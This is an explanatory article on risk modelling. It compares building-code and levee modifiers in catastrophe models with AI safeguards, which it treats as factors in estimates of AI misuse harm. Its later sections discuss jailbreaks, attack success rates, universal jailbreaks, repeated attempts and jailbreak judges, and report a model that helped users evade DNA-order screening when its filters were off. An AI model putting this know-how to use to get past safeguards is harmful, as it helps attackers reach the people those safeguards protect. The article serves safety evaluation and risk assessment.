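# Safeguard strength as a vulnerability modifier in AI risk models

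## How building codes and construction class enter a catastrophe model

A catastrophe model is a computer program that estimates how much damage earthquakes, hurricanes, floods and similar events would do to a given set of property. Insurers use these models to set prices and to work out how large a loss they could survive, and public agencies use them for planning. The estimate depends on the buildings as well as the event. The same earthquake can do very different amounts of damage to two houses on one street if only one has a frame that meets a modern seismic code, so the models record each building's construction and adjust its damage curve to match.

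Analysts who estimate the harm from misuse of artificial intelligence have a similar problem. Two AI models may be equally capable of helping someone break into a computer network, yet anyone can get that help from one by asking, while getting it from the other takes an attacker days of work. The difference is their safeguards, the measures that make a deployed AI model harder to misuse. Safeguard strength could serve as a *vulnerability modifier* in an AI risk estimate, as construction class does in a property estimate. A vulnerability modifier is a recorded feature of the thing at risk that shifts or scales its vulnerability curve. Whether buildings are a good precedent depends on how the modifier works for a house and how much of it engineers measured rather than assumed.

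### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Catastrophe models build a loss from three parts. Hazard is the intensity of the event at a particular site, such as the peak acceleration of the ground, the wind speed or the depth of water. Exposure is the property standing there and what it is worth. Vulnerability connects them: it is the share of the value that an event of that intensity destroys. *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils Following the Catastrophe Modeling Paradigm* puts the relation in one line, here in slightly simplified notation:

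L = A · f(I, θ)

L is the loss, A the value of the exposed asset, I the intensity of the hazard and θ the characteristics of the asset. Construction class and building code are part of θ. A stronger frame does not change how hard the ground shakes, so the code leaves I unchanged and affects the loss only through f.

The function f gives the damage ratio. Verisk, a company that builds catastrophe models, defines this as the cost of repairing a building divided by the cost of replacing it, and notes that it can exceed 1 because some repairs cost more than rebuilding. A vulnerability curve gives the expected damage ratio at each level of intensity, and its shape depends on the peril. For a wood-frame house, flood damage rises quickly once the water is about a foot deep and more slowly after three to five feet, while wind causes little damage below about 90 to 100 miles per hour and a great deal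 above that.

A fragility curve gives, for each intensity, the probability that a building reaches a stated level of damage, such as large diagonal cracks across its walls. The curve does not include costs, so a modeller also needs a repair cost for each level of damage to derive vulnerability from it.

A full model repeats the calculation for a large set of simulated events, each with its own yearly frequency. *Risk caused by the propagation of earthquake losses through the economy* gives the two usual summaries of the results. Average annual loss is the sum of each event's expected loss times its frequency. The loss exceedance curve shows how often, on average, losses would exceed any given amount. Insurers use the curve to find a probable maximum loss, which is the loss expected to be exceeded at a frequency they choose, such as once in a hundred years.

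### One house in one earthquake

Hazus, the loss-estimation software of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), has public documentation, unlike most commercial models. FEMA's *Hazus Earthquake Model Technical Manual* (2024) sorts buildings into 36 types and gives each type separate curves for each seismic design level, from "pre-code" up. The manual describes Hazus 6.1, but FEMA (2026) has since released version 7.2 and stopped supporting 6.1.

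The fragility curves are lognormal. The probability that a building reaches damage state *d* or worse, at ground acceleration *x*, is

P(D ≥ d | x) = Φ( ln(x / m) / β )

Here *m* is the median, the acceleration at which half of such buildings reach that state. β is the spread, and a larger β makes the curve climb more gradually. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability.

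Consistent with the table below, the example here is a light wood-frame house, the ordinary American detached home, shaken at 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity. For this type, "extensive" damage means large diagonal cracks across the walls that resist sideways force, the collapse of most brick chimneys, and possibly the house slipping on its foundations. The high-code median for extensive damage is 1.28 g. The natural logarithm of 0.5/1.28 is −0.94; dividing by a β of 0.64 gives −1.47, and Φ of that is 0.071. The same calculation for the other design levels gives the third column of the table.

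| Design level | Median for extensive damage | Probability of extensive damage or worse at 0.5 g | Damage ratio at 0.5 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-code | 0.51 g | 48.8% | 39% |
| Low-code | 0.61 g | 37.8% | 30% |
| Moderate-code | 0.91 g | 17.5% | 16% |
| High-code | 1.28 g | 7.1% | 8.5% |

Calculating the last column requires repair costs. For a single-family house, FEMA's ratios for the frame, the partitions and the equipment add up to 2% of replacement value for slight damage, 10% for moderate, 44.7% for extensive and 100% for complete. Hazus tracks the frame and the other components separately, but to keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes they always reach the same damage state together. At 0.5 g, the high-code house then has a 15% chance of no damage, 41% of slight, 37% of moderate, 5.6% of extensive and 1.5% of complete. Weighting the repair ratios by those chances gives a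 damage ratio of 8.5%. If the house would cost a hypothetical $400,000 to rebuild, the expected loss is about $34,000. A pre-code house of the same value has an expected loss of about $156,000, of which about $100,000 comes from its one-in-four chance of complete damage.

The table's medians are mostly assumptions based on engineering, not measurements. FEMA derives them from how far a building can lean before it fails, and the differences between code levels rest partly on rules of thumb. FEMA generally assumes that a moderate-code building reaches complete damage at 75% of the lean that a high-code building can take, and a pre-code building at 80% of the lean that a low-code building can take. Every building type also gets the same spread, 0.64, which combines 0.4 for uncertainty about the damage threshold with 0.5 for variation in ground motion (the square root of 0.4² + 0.5²). The ground-acceleration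 curves also assume a large western US earthquake on soil, at least 15 kilometres away. FEMA offers these curves as guidance, while the Hazus software itself uses the building's sideways displacement.

The modeller assigns a house to a row of the table by its year of construction and seismic zone, without testing the frame. The US Geological Survey's *Selecting Model Building Type and Code Era* reproduces the lookup table from the 2003 Hazus manual. In the most seismically active zone, buildings from after 1975 count as high-code, those from 1941 to 1975 as moderate-code and older ones as pre-code. Light wood-frame houses are never classed as pre-code, so one built before 1941 in that zone counts as moderate-code. The realistic comparison between such a house and a modern one is therefore 17.5% against 7.1%, a factor of two and a half, compared with a factor of seven between the table's extreme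 rows.

### Moving a curve and scaling it

In Hazus, a stricter building code shifts a house's fragility curve toward stronger shaking. A pre-code house has a 50% chance of extensive damage at 0.51 g, and a high-code house has the same chance at 1.28 g. Both curves have the same spread (β), so the high-code curve is the pre-code curve with every acceleration multiplied by about 2.5. A high-code house shaken at 0.5 g is therefore about as likely to suffer extensive damage as a pre-code house shaken at 0.2 g.

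Multiplying the height of the curve is a different operation. Someone who had data only at 0.5 g might notice that the high-code probability is 0.146 of the pre-code one, and apply 0.146 everywhere. The results, computed from the same FEMA medians, come apart quickly:

| Ground acceleration | Pre-code house | High-code house (curve moved) | Pre-code × 0.146 (curve scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 g | 7.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
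| 0.5 g | 48.8% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 1.0 g | 85.4% | 35.0% | 12.4% |
| 2.0 g | 98.4% | 75.7% | 14.3% |

A constant multiplier caps the scaled curve at 14.6%, however hard the ground shakes, which amounts to assuming that about 85% of these houses are indestructible. The moved curve has no such cap. It gives the house a margin of safety that a strong enough earthquake can exceed. In weak shaking, the multiplier errs in the other direction and overstates damage to the better-built house.

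Scaling is sometimes the right choice, and Hazus uses it for foundations. For a building on piles or another deep foundation, FEMA divides the probability of extensive or complete damage by 10 when the ground settles and by 2 when it spreads sideways. These factors are engineering judgment, and FEMA says that no data-based relationship was available for the underlying curves. The difference between the two factors also shows how much a modifier depends on the type of failure.

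Even when a building code shifts the damage curves, describing the shift can take more than one number. Going from pre-code to high-code raises the median for slight damage by a factor of only 1.4 (0.18 g to 0.26 g), for moderate damage by 1.9, and for complete damage by 2.6. The code protects occupants much more than it protects plaster, so an analyst who measured its value by counting cracked walls would badly underestimate it.

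Steep curves also magnify small errors in intensity into large errors in estimated damage. Verisk puts the error of even the best wind instruments at 5 to 10%, and says this can make the damage estimate wrong by 50 to 100%.

### Primary characteristics and secondary modifiers

A building's primary characteristics are its construction, occupancy, height and year built. Together they select the base curve, and an insurer normally has them on file. According to the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2024), one US hurricane model varies its vulnerability curves by these four characteristics and by region. Such curves can change considerably when a model is revised. In Guy Carpenter's review of a new version of this model, average annual loss on its test portfolio rose by 35 to 45% for commercial buildings in the Southeast and fell by 5 to 10% for homes in the Northeast, though the curves explain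 only some of this because other parts of the model also changed.

Secondary modifiers adjust the base curve for details that the primary characteristics leave out. For wind, these include the shape of the roof, how its deck is nailed down, the straps or clips that tie the roof to the walls, and window shutters. Florida requires insurers to give premium credits for several of them. For earthquakes, it matters a great deal whether the frame is bolted to its foundation. Recording these details requires an inspection, so the fields are often blank, and the model then usually uses the average for the building's class.

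Each modifier is specific to one peril. Verisk gives the example of the heavy tiled roof common in Japan, which resists typhoon uplift but increases the load on the house in an earthquake. A single "strength" score for such a house would be wrong for at least one of the two perils.

*The Effects of Revealed Information on Catastrophe Loss Projection Models' Characterization of Risk* (Karl, Medders and Maroney, 2016) examines how much these details change the loss estimate for a whole portfolio. The study ran Florida Atlantic University's buildings through two firms' commercial hurricane models, once without the buildings' secondary mitigation features and once with them. Adding the features changed the probable maximum loss, which reflects rare, severe storms, substantially more than it changed the average annual loss.

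Karl and colleagues thought the larger effect in the tail was less intuitive than the fact that mitigation lowers modelled losses, and the Hazus arithmetic supports that view. When a curve moves along the intensity axis, the proportional reduction in risk is greatest in weak events: the high-code house has about a fortieth of the pre-code risk at 0.2 g and about three quarters of it at 2 g. The larger effect must therefore have a more specific cause, such as how the two firms' models apply the features or which storms dominate the losses at that site. The study also compares model outputs only with each other, for one university. It is good evidence that omitting secondary information can distort loss estimates most in the tail, where insurers care most, but it doesn't test whether the shutters would hold.

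### Codes on paper and enforced codes

A code strengthens a house only if the builder follows it. Verisk observes that local governments can adopt a new code fairly quickly, but that putting it into practice takes longer because of a lack of money, training and staff. In hurricane states, coastal counties enforce codes more strictly than inland ones. Several jurisdictions in Mississippi don't require buildings to meet any code. A model that infers the code from the year of construction may therefore overestimate the strength of a house where no code was enforced.

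American insurers use grades of local building departments. ISO, an insurance-data organisation, runs the grading scheme across most of the country and describes it in *Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule (BCEGS®)*. Its staff collect 1,243 data points on how a community administers its code, reviews building plans and inspects sites. They calculate a score from 0 to 100, separately for small homes and commercial buildings, and convert it to a class from 1 (the best) to 10. Claims Journal (2017) gives the weights as 54% for administration, 23% for plan review and 23% for field inspection.

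ISO gives more weight to the staff who enforce a building code than to the text of the code. In a brochure with data from 2010, it allots 33.5 points to the training, certification and experience of staff, 8 to adopting an up-to-date code and 4 to leaving that code free of weakening amendments. A town with an ageing code and good inspectors can therefore outscore one that has the newest code but nobody to enforce it. Inspection staffing is worth 9 points, and a department earns all of them only if it has enough inspectors that none has more than ten inspections a day. The brochure's sample department earns 8 points for inspection staffing, 4.8 for its code and none for amendments.

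Three features of the scale matter to anyone who wants to copy it. The classes are uneven. Class 1 covers 7 points, from 93 to 100, and class 8 covers 14, from 25 to just under 39, so a one-class difference does not correspond to a fixed difference in points, let alone in damage. Each building keeps the grade its community held in the year of construction, which is sensible because a department's improvements in 2026 do not strengthen a roof built in 2004. ISO also has a separate code, class 99, for departments that decline to take part or fall short of the minimum requirements, and for buildings older than the first grading. This keeps missing grades visible in the record, whereas substituting an average would hide them.

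ISO typically regrades a department every five years, according to Claims Journal. MTAS, the University of Tennessee's advisory service for towns, reports that ISO has carried out surveys since 1995 and holds data on more than 15,000 departments serving about 87% of the US population. According to FEMA's *BCEGS* entry, Hawaii, Idaho, Louisiana, Mississippi and Washington do not take part. The schedule measures the building department's effort and competence. ISO says towns with well-enforced codes "should demonstrate better loss experience", but only insurance claims can confirm this.

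### What AI safeguards are

A company that offers an AI model through an app or an API normally runs several safeguards, which apply to a user's request in a rough order.

The company first checks the account. It may ask for a payment card, a phone number or proof of identity, and it may keep the riskiest capabilities for customers it has vetted, such as security firms. Next, an input filter, usually a smaller AI model trained to recognise dangerous requests, can block a request before the main model receives it. The main model has also had refusal training, in which its developers rewarded it for refusing to give instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, and for still answering ordinary chemistry questions. If it answers a dangerous request anyway, an output filter checks the text and can cut it off partway.

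Monitoring backs up all of these, often after the user already has the answer. Automated systems search conversation logs for signs of misuse, including patterns across many requests that look harmless individually. They pass the worst cases to human reviewers, who can close the account or alert the authorities.

Attackers usually use a jailbreak, an input or procedure that gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks are a single cleverly worded prompt, and others take a long conversation or an automated search through thousands of variations. The layers matter because the output filter may still catch the response to a prompt that defeats the refusal training, and an attacker who beats both leaves failed attempts on an account, where a monitor can find them.

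Refusal training is the only one of these safeguards stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The filters, account checks and monitoring are part of the service around the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose weights are public, runs it without the provider's other safeguards and can retrain it until it no longer refuses.

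## Choosing which part of the risk equation a safeguard changes

An analyst who wants to quantify these safeguards must first decide where in the risk calculation to include them. A building code affects only the damage curve, but an AI safeguard could be included in several places, and the choice can change the estimated risk by a large factor.

### Attempts, success and harm

Estimates of AI misuse usually start from a product of three terms. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it for each type of attack as

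E[H] = N × P × h

E[H] is the expected harm per year, N the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the average harm from a success. The analyst calculates E[H] for a world without AI and for one with it, and the difference is the expected harm that AI adds.

For example, Anterola and colleagues assume that, without AI, large companies would face 50,000 ransomware attempts a year, with a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume that AI adds 5,000 attempts, of which 60% succeed, causing another $12 billion of harm. Only the 60% is based on a test, in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 trials. Applying that rate to attacks on real companies is a further assumption.

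The 60% success rate applies only to the added attempts. If the original 50,000 attempts also began to succeed 60% of the time, AI would add $32 billion of harm instead of $12 billion. Identity checks that kept out newcomers but let established gangs through would then prevent $12 billion and leave the other $20 billion.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the terms more finely. They split N into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, because AI can both draw in new attackers and let existing ones work faster. They split P into the steps of an attack. These divisions make it easier to see where each safeguard belongs:

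| Safeguard | Term it mainly changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and vetting | Number of attackers | Fewer attackers get an account |
| Rate limits | Attempts per attacker | Each account supports fewer attacks |
| Refusal training and filters | Number of attackers, or probability of success | Some attackers get no help, and others get worse help |
| Monitoring and account closure | Attempts per attacker, sometimes probability of success | A ban prevents later attempts and may interrupt one in progress |
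| Warnings to victims or police | Probability of success, or harm per success | The victim can block the attack or limit the damage |

Refusals and filters are the hardest safeguards to place in the risk equation. An attacker who gets no help may give up, or may carry on without AI at the old success rate. Either way, the safeguard doesn't make the world safer than it was before the AI model existed, so a safeguard factor should multiply only the harm that AI adds. In the ransomware example, a safeguard that halves the added harm lowers the total from $112 billion to $106 billion. Halving the whole total would give $56 billion, which wrongly counts $50 billion of ransomware harm unrelated to the AI model as prevented.

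### A levee more than a building code

An AI model's safeguards stand between the source of a danger and everyone it threatens, much as a levee stands between a river and a town. A building code works differently, by strengthening the property that would be damaged. For a hospital facing a ransomware gang, the equivalent of a building code is its own passwords and backups, which stay the same whether or not the gang's chatbot refuses to help.

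Flood modellers have already had to decide which part of the risk equation a levee changes. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2021), which sets standards for catastrophe models in that state, puts the modelling of major flood control measures under its hydrological and hydraulic standards. Those standards cover the hazard, and separate ones cover the vulnerability of buildings.

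A drawback of counting a levee as part of the hazard is that analysts may treat its protection as all-or-nothing. *Levees and the National Flood Insurance Program* (National Research Council, 2013) uses that term for the federal flood insurance programme's approach at the time. The programme accredited levees that met its standards for holding back a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. Its analysis treated an accredited levee as part of the river's hydraulics and assumed that it would hold. It ignored every other levee, even one that offered considerable protection.

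The assumption failed badly in February 1986, when a certified levee on California's Yuba River gave way after the flood had peaked 8.6 feet below its top. Water poured through a breach 170 feet wide and covered entire neighbourhoods, killing people and causing $1.5 billion in losses. The National Research Council recommended estimating how likely floods of each size are, then, as a separate step, how likely the levee is to fail or be overtopped in each, and then the consequences. The Congressional Research Service's *Levee Safety and Risk* also lists the levee's performance as a separate factor from the hazard.

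AI risk estimates can go wrong in both of the ways the flood programme did. An analyst might treat a company's safeguards like an accredited levee and set misuse to zero because they passed a test, or treat them like an unaccredited levee and give them no credit because someone has broken them.

AI safeguards also fail like levees. A breached levee floods every house behind it, whereas a badly nailed roof endangers only one. Similarly, a universal jailbreak, meaning a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, removes protection from all potential victims at once. The comparison is imperfect because attackers, unlike rivers, deliberately look for the weak spot and can move to another company's model.

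### Vulnerability, hazard or access

Safeguards can be treated as changing vulnerability if the AI service itself is considered the thing under attack. In the earthquake analogy, the attacker's effort corresponds to ground acceleration, and a successful jailbreak corresponds to structural damage. A stronger safeguard moves the fragility curve toward greater effort, as a stricter building code moves a house's curve toward stronger shaking. This approach accounts for the fact that an attacker with a week can often do what one with an hour cannot. It also suits the evidence that evaluators collect. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has outlined how to estimate the effort needed to evade safeguards and connect it to a risk model. The drawback is that the harm falls on people outside the service, so the analyst still needs the rest of the equation to get from a broken safeguard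 to a loss.

Another option is to treat safeguards as hazard reduction and count only the AI-enabled attacks that get past them. This requires the least change to an existing model, because everything after N stays the same. But readers see only a single reduced N, so they can't tell how much of the reduction depends on the safeguards, and modelers have no separate number to update when someone publishes a new jailbreak.

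The simplest approach is to treat a safeguard as access control and add a factor between 0 and 1 for the probability that an attacker obtains the dangerous capability. This factor is explicit, so others can dispute it. But using a single constant implies that the safeguard gives the same proportional protection against a casual attacker as against an intelligence agency. The 0.146 multiplier for the high-code house has the same fault. Access is also usually partial or delayed. An attacker may get a vague answer, or a good one after three days.

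The levee precedent supports modelling the safeguard as a separate step, with a curve that gives the probability of a breach at each level of attacker effort. That probability then changes N or P. In this model, safeguard strength can accurately be called a "vulnerability modifier", as long as "vulnerability" refers to the AI service. The victim's defences need a separate curve later in the calculation.

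Wherever a safeguard enters the risk equation, each mechanism should lower the estimate only once. Murray and colleagues follow this rule when they build a model. They leave out any step if an earlier one already covers the way it could fail. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the rule to nine types of cyberattack. It sometimes sets the attacker's chance of evading defences to 100%, because the success rates of the other steps already account for evasion.

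Applying the same test result to two terms of the risk equation overstates a safeguard's effect. Suppose a test finds that a filter denies help to 80% of attackers, and an analyst uses that result to multiply both N and P by 0.2. The estimated risk falls 25-fold, but the test supports only a fivefold reduction.

The data can introduce the same mistake. If evaluators measured a model's hacking ability while it was refusing some of the tasks, its score already reflects the refusals, and a further discount for refusal training counts them twice. Incident figures from a year when the filters were running have the same problem.

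A safeguard that lowers P can also lower N indirectly, because some attackers may stop trying if their attacks are less likely to succeed. The drop in N needs its own evidence. Murray and colleagues expect more attackers to try when success is more likely, but acknowledge that their method does not model this connection.

### The exposure scalar

Anterola and colleagues treat safeguards as access control, but they use a different factor for each release condition and each type of attacker. They call it the exposure scalar. It is the AI-enabled harm under one release condition divided by the harm under ordinary public access. "Exposure" here means attackers' access to the model, whereas in a catastrophe model it means the property at risk. The formula is

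s = A × C × T × D + L

A is actor access, the share of attackers of a given type who can get in. C is the share of the model's dangerous capability that they can still use, and T is throughput, the volume of work they can get out of it. D is detection failure, the share of misuse that goes unnoticed. L is leakage, the exposure that remains through routes such as insiders or theft of the model. (A and L have no connection with the asset value and loss in the catastrophe formula.)

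In an example with invented values, a service is open to anyone, so A is 1. Its filters leave attackers 80% of the capability, its rate limits leave them 90% of the volume, and its monitors miss 80% of misuse. The product is 0.576, and adding leakage (L) of 0.02 brings s to 0.596. Many other combinations would give the same total, so readers cannot tell from s alone how much each safeguard contributes. Because leakage is added at the end, s cannot fall below L, however good the filters become.

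Anterola and colleagues sort attackers into five tiers, from low-skill, high-volume scammers (AT1) to nation states (AT5), and assume these values:

| Release condition | AT1 | AT2 | AT3 | AT4 | AT5 | AI-enabled harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access (reference) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | $67.9 billion |
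| Safety-filtered access | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access, for vetted customers | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

All the scalars in the table are assumptions. Anterola and colleagues call them "uncited author priors" and list what an auditor would have to measure to replace them, including how often identity checks accept impostors, how often jailbreaks succeed and how often criminals take over legitimate accounts. Since filtered access has its own row, the reference row must represent access without those filters. An analyst who applied 0.60 to harm observed from a product that already has filters would count the filters twice.

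The trusted-access value, A, rises with attacker skill because vetting stops amateurs, while a state can pose as a legitimate customer. Anterola and colleagues set A at 0.01 for the lowest tier and close to 1 for the highest. Dividing each scalar by its A shows that the other safeguards together must cut the remaining harm to at most 10% for scammers and 9% for states. This implies that a state admitted to the vetted programme still does less than a tenth of the harm it could do with public access, which is a strong assumption about the attackers who are best at hiding.

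The filtered-access values show the opposite trend, falling from 0.60 for scammers to 0.45 for states, which implies that filters work better against more skilled attackers. Anterola and colleagues give no reason for this. One possible reason is that a request for a new software exploit is easier to recognise than a request for a persuasive email. But skilled attackers are also more likely to find a jailbreak, so the true values could easily rise with skill instead.

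### How much reduction would be enough

The scalar can also be worked backwards. Anterola and colleagues choose an acceptable level of harm and ask how small s must be to reach it. Their benchmark is $1 billion, taken from SB 53, a 2025 California law that counts damage above that amount as catastrophic. For a model at the level of Mythos Preview, they estimate that public access adds $67.9 billion of harm a year, so

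maximum s = $1 billion / $67.9 billion = 0.0147

To meet a $1 billion benchmark, safeguards would have to cut AI-enabled harm to about 1.5% of its level under public access. A $500 million benchmark would require a cut to 0.74%. Harm under safety-filtered access would be $39.3 billion, nearly 40 times the $1 billion benchmark, while harm under trusted access would be well below that benchmark.

That result depends heavily on the trusted-access scalar assumed for organised groups that attack large companies (AT3), which is 0.009. These groups account for $18 billion of the harm under public access. If their scalar were 0.047, close to the value Anterola and colleagues assume for the next tier up, harm under trusted access would reach the $1 billion limit.

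The dollar figures for harm are also uncertain because they all scale with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that interval, the harm under public access rises from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, and the maximum s falls from 7.4% to 0.7%. Anterola and colleagues also leave out any help that AI gives to defenders. They calculate that if this help offset three quarters of the harm from the two lowest tiers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, which would raise the maximum s to about 3.3%.

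The total depends little on the one capability tested. About 73% of it comes from the two lowest tiers, through phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware against small firms. By the same method, a model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm and require s to be 2% or less. The $1 billion benchmark isn't a close match for the total either, because the law refers to a single incident and the $67.9 billion covers a year of mostly small ones. Anterola and colleagues use the benchmark only as an order of magnitude.

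They make a strong claim only about public access, where the harm exceeds $1 billion a year across the whole range of baselines. They present the 1.5% as a target for auditors and do not claim that any existing safeguard reaches it. Even as a rough target, it requires precise evidence, because a test that can't distinguish 1% of the original harm from 5% can't establish whether a trusted-access programme is good enough.

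### Models that leave safeguards out

The companion cyber models treat safeguards much more simply. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed the safeguards or because they are using a modified open-weight model. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could add a factor for the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. They left it out because reports at the time showed that even the leading models were still vulnerable to jailbreaks, so determined attackers could reach most capabilities.

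This is reasonable as a worst case, but it treats safeguards like an unaccredited levee, giving one that takes an attacker a week of work to break no more credit than one that takes a minute. The word "determined" also matters, because much of the harm in Anterola and colleagues' estimates comes from low-skill scammers, who may not persist.

The effect of the omission depends on the release condition. Complete access has a factor of 1, so the omission makes no difference. For safety-filtered access, Anterola and colleagues assume a factor of 0.45 to 0.60, so the two approaches differ about twofold, which is small compared with the tenfold range in the dollar baseline. For trusted access, the approaches differ 11-fold for nation states and 1,000-fold for scammers. If these assumed factors are roughly right, an analyst can ignore the filters on a public chatbot but not the vetting in a restricted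 programme.

The numbers in the cyber models come mostly from elicitation. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. Claude also estimated the ransomware scenario, and there the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than it did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

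Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. Their warning also applies to anything multiplied by those numbers. If a well-designed test shows that a safeguard removes 70% of AI-enabled harm, and the harm estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the remaining harm in dollars will be wrong by a factor of ten too. The percentage reduction is therefore worth reporting separately from the dollar figure, so that readers can still use it if the harm estimate is wrong.

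Murray and colleagues' method for setting limits leads to much the same calculation as the 1.5% target. They propose translating an overall risk limit into a limit for each scenario, working out how much mitigation each limit requires, and comparing the required mitigation with the measured effect of existing safeguards. Developers are at an early stage with that last step. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some have begun exploring structured ways to turn safeguard evaluations into estimates of the remaining risk.

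## Measuring refusal robustness and the cost of breaking a safeguard

Anterola and colleagues assumed the values of all their exposure scalars. To replace an assumed value with a measured one, an analyst needs evidence of refusal robustness, which is how well a model keeps withholding harmful help from someone trying to get it. Evaluators either count how often attacks succeed or record how much time or money an attacker has to spend.

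### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a usable answer. Published rates run from about 1% to 100%, partly because evaluators count different things. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates of up to 88% when researchers at Cisco, a networking company, had up to five turns of conversation. The AI security company Gray Swan keeps a public record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives a 6.2% chance that a single attempt breaks Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon on requests about biological weapons. The two tests differ in too many ways to show whether safeguards improved between July 2026, when Cisco published, and November, when Gemini 4 Neon came out.

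The simplest test is to ask a model for something dangerous, without using a jailbreak, and record whether it refuses. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four models before attacking them. They sent each of 360 harmful requests ten times and counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies gave real help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one request, so their plain refusal rates were equal. But when the researchers tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on each, 18 worked against Gemini on at least 75% of the requests in some domain, while none worked that well against GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI, refused 96% of the plain requests but was the cheapest of the four models to break.

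A refusal rate for a whole service can also hide a missing layer of protection. This autumn, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested whether OpenAI's model would help users evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With all the production safeguards on, every version refused every request. With the biological filters off, an early version refused only 2.1%, although previous pre-release models had refused everything under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. Testing only the finished service would have shown a 100% refusal rate both before and after the repair.

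A model's refusal rate on the same prompts can also change after launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' responses to a fixed set of 542 biology prompts. Most models barely changed between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. Reports of a refusal rate should therefore include the test date and the safeguards that were running.

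### Repeated attempts

A determined attacker who fails will try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Applied to Gray Swan's measured rates for biological requests, the formula gives these results:

| Model | One attempt (measured) | 10 attempts (calculated) | 100 attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
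| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.3% | 29% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |

Gemini 4 Neon is about twice as likely as GPT-6.2 Astra to break on a single attempt, but after a hundred attempts the two are almost equally likely to have broken.

The independence assumption is doubtful, though. An average of 2.9% could mean that 2.9% of attacks always work and the rest never do. In that case repeating a failed attack would achieve nothing, and the attacker would have to find a different one.

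People also differ in how often they break safeguards. One tally of Gray Swan's public red-teaming contests, in which people attack AI systems to test them, covers 4,508 participants who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8% of the messages broke a model, but only 1,179 people, or 26%, ever succeeded. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent that many would almost certainly succeed. Some of the gap probably comes from people who sent a few messages and left. But those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that ability and persistence are concentrated in a minority. A single average rate will therefore overstate the threat from most people and understate the threat from that minority.

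The success rate for a single attempt is only one point near the bottom of an AI service's fragility curve. Evaluators would have to publish success rates by number of attempts and type of attacker to draw the rest.

### Judges and their errors

Timm and colleagues used an AI model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge whether each answer counted as a success. The model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 on compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on harmful content.

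Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 answers by hand, and reviewers did a second, blind check of every answer on which the labellers and the automated judge disagreed. In the final comparison, the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes (33% in biology and 11% in cyber). The labellers specialised in red-teaming, not chemistry or biology, and they checked whether answers were specific and usable, not whether they were correct.

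Misses on this scale can change a study's result when its threshold is high. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. If the judge's misses fell at random, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and would not count as universal. At the judge's error rates for all domains combined, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

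The misses can't be entirely random, because Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an older model, Grok 4.3. Perhaps the judge mostly misses vague or partial answers, which weak jailbreaks produce more often. Even so, the published counts are probably too low, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge, and finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber.

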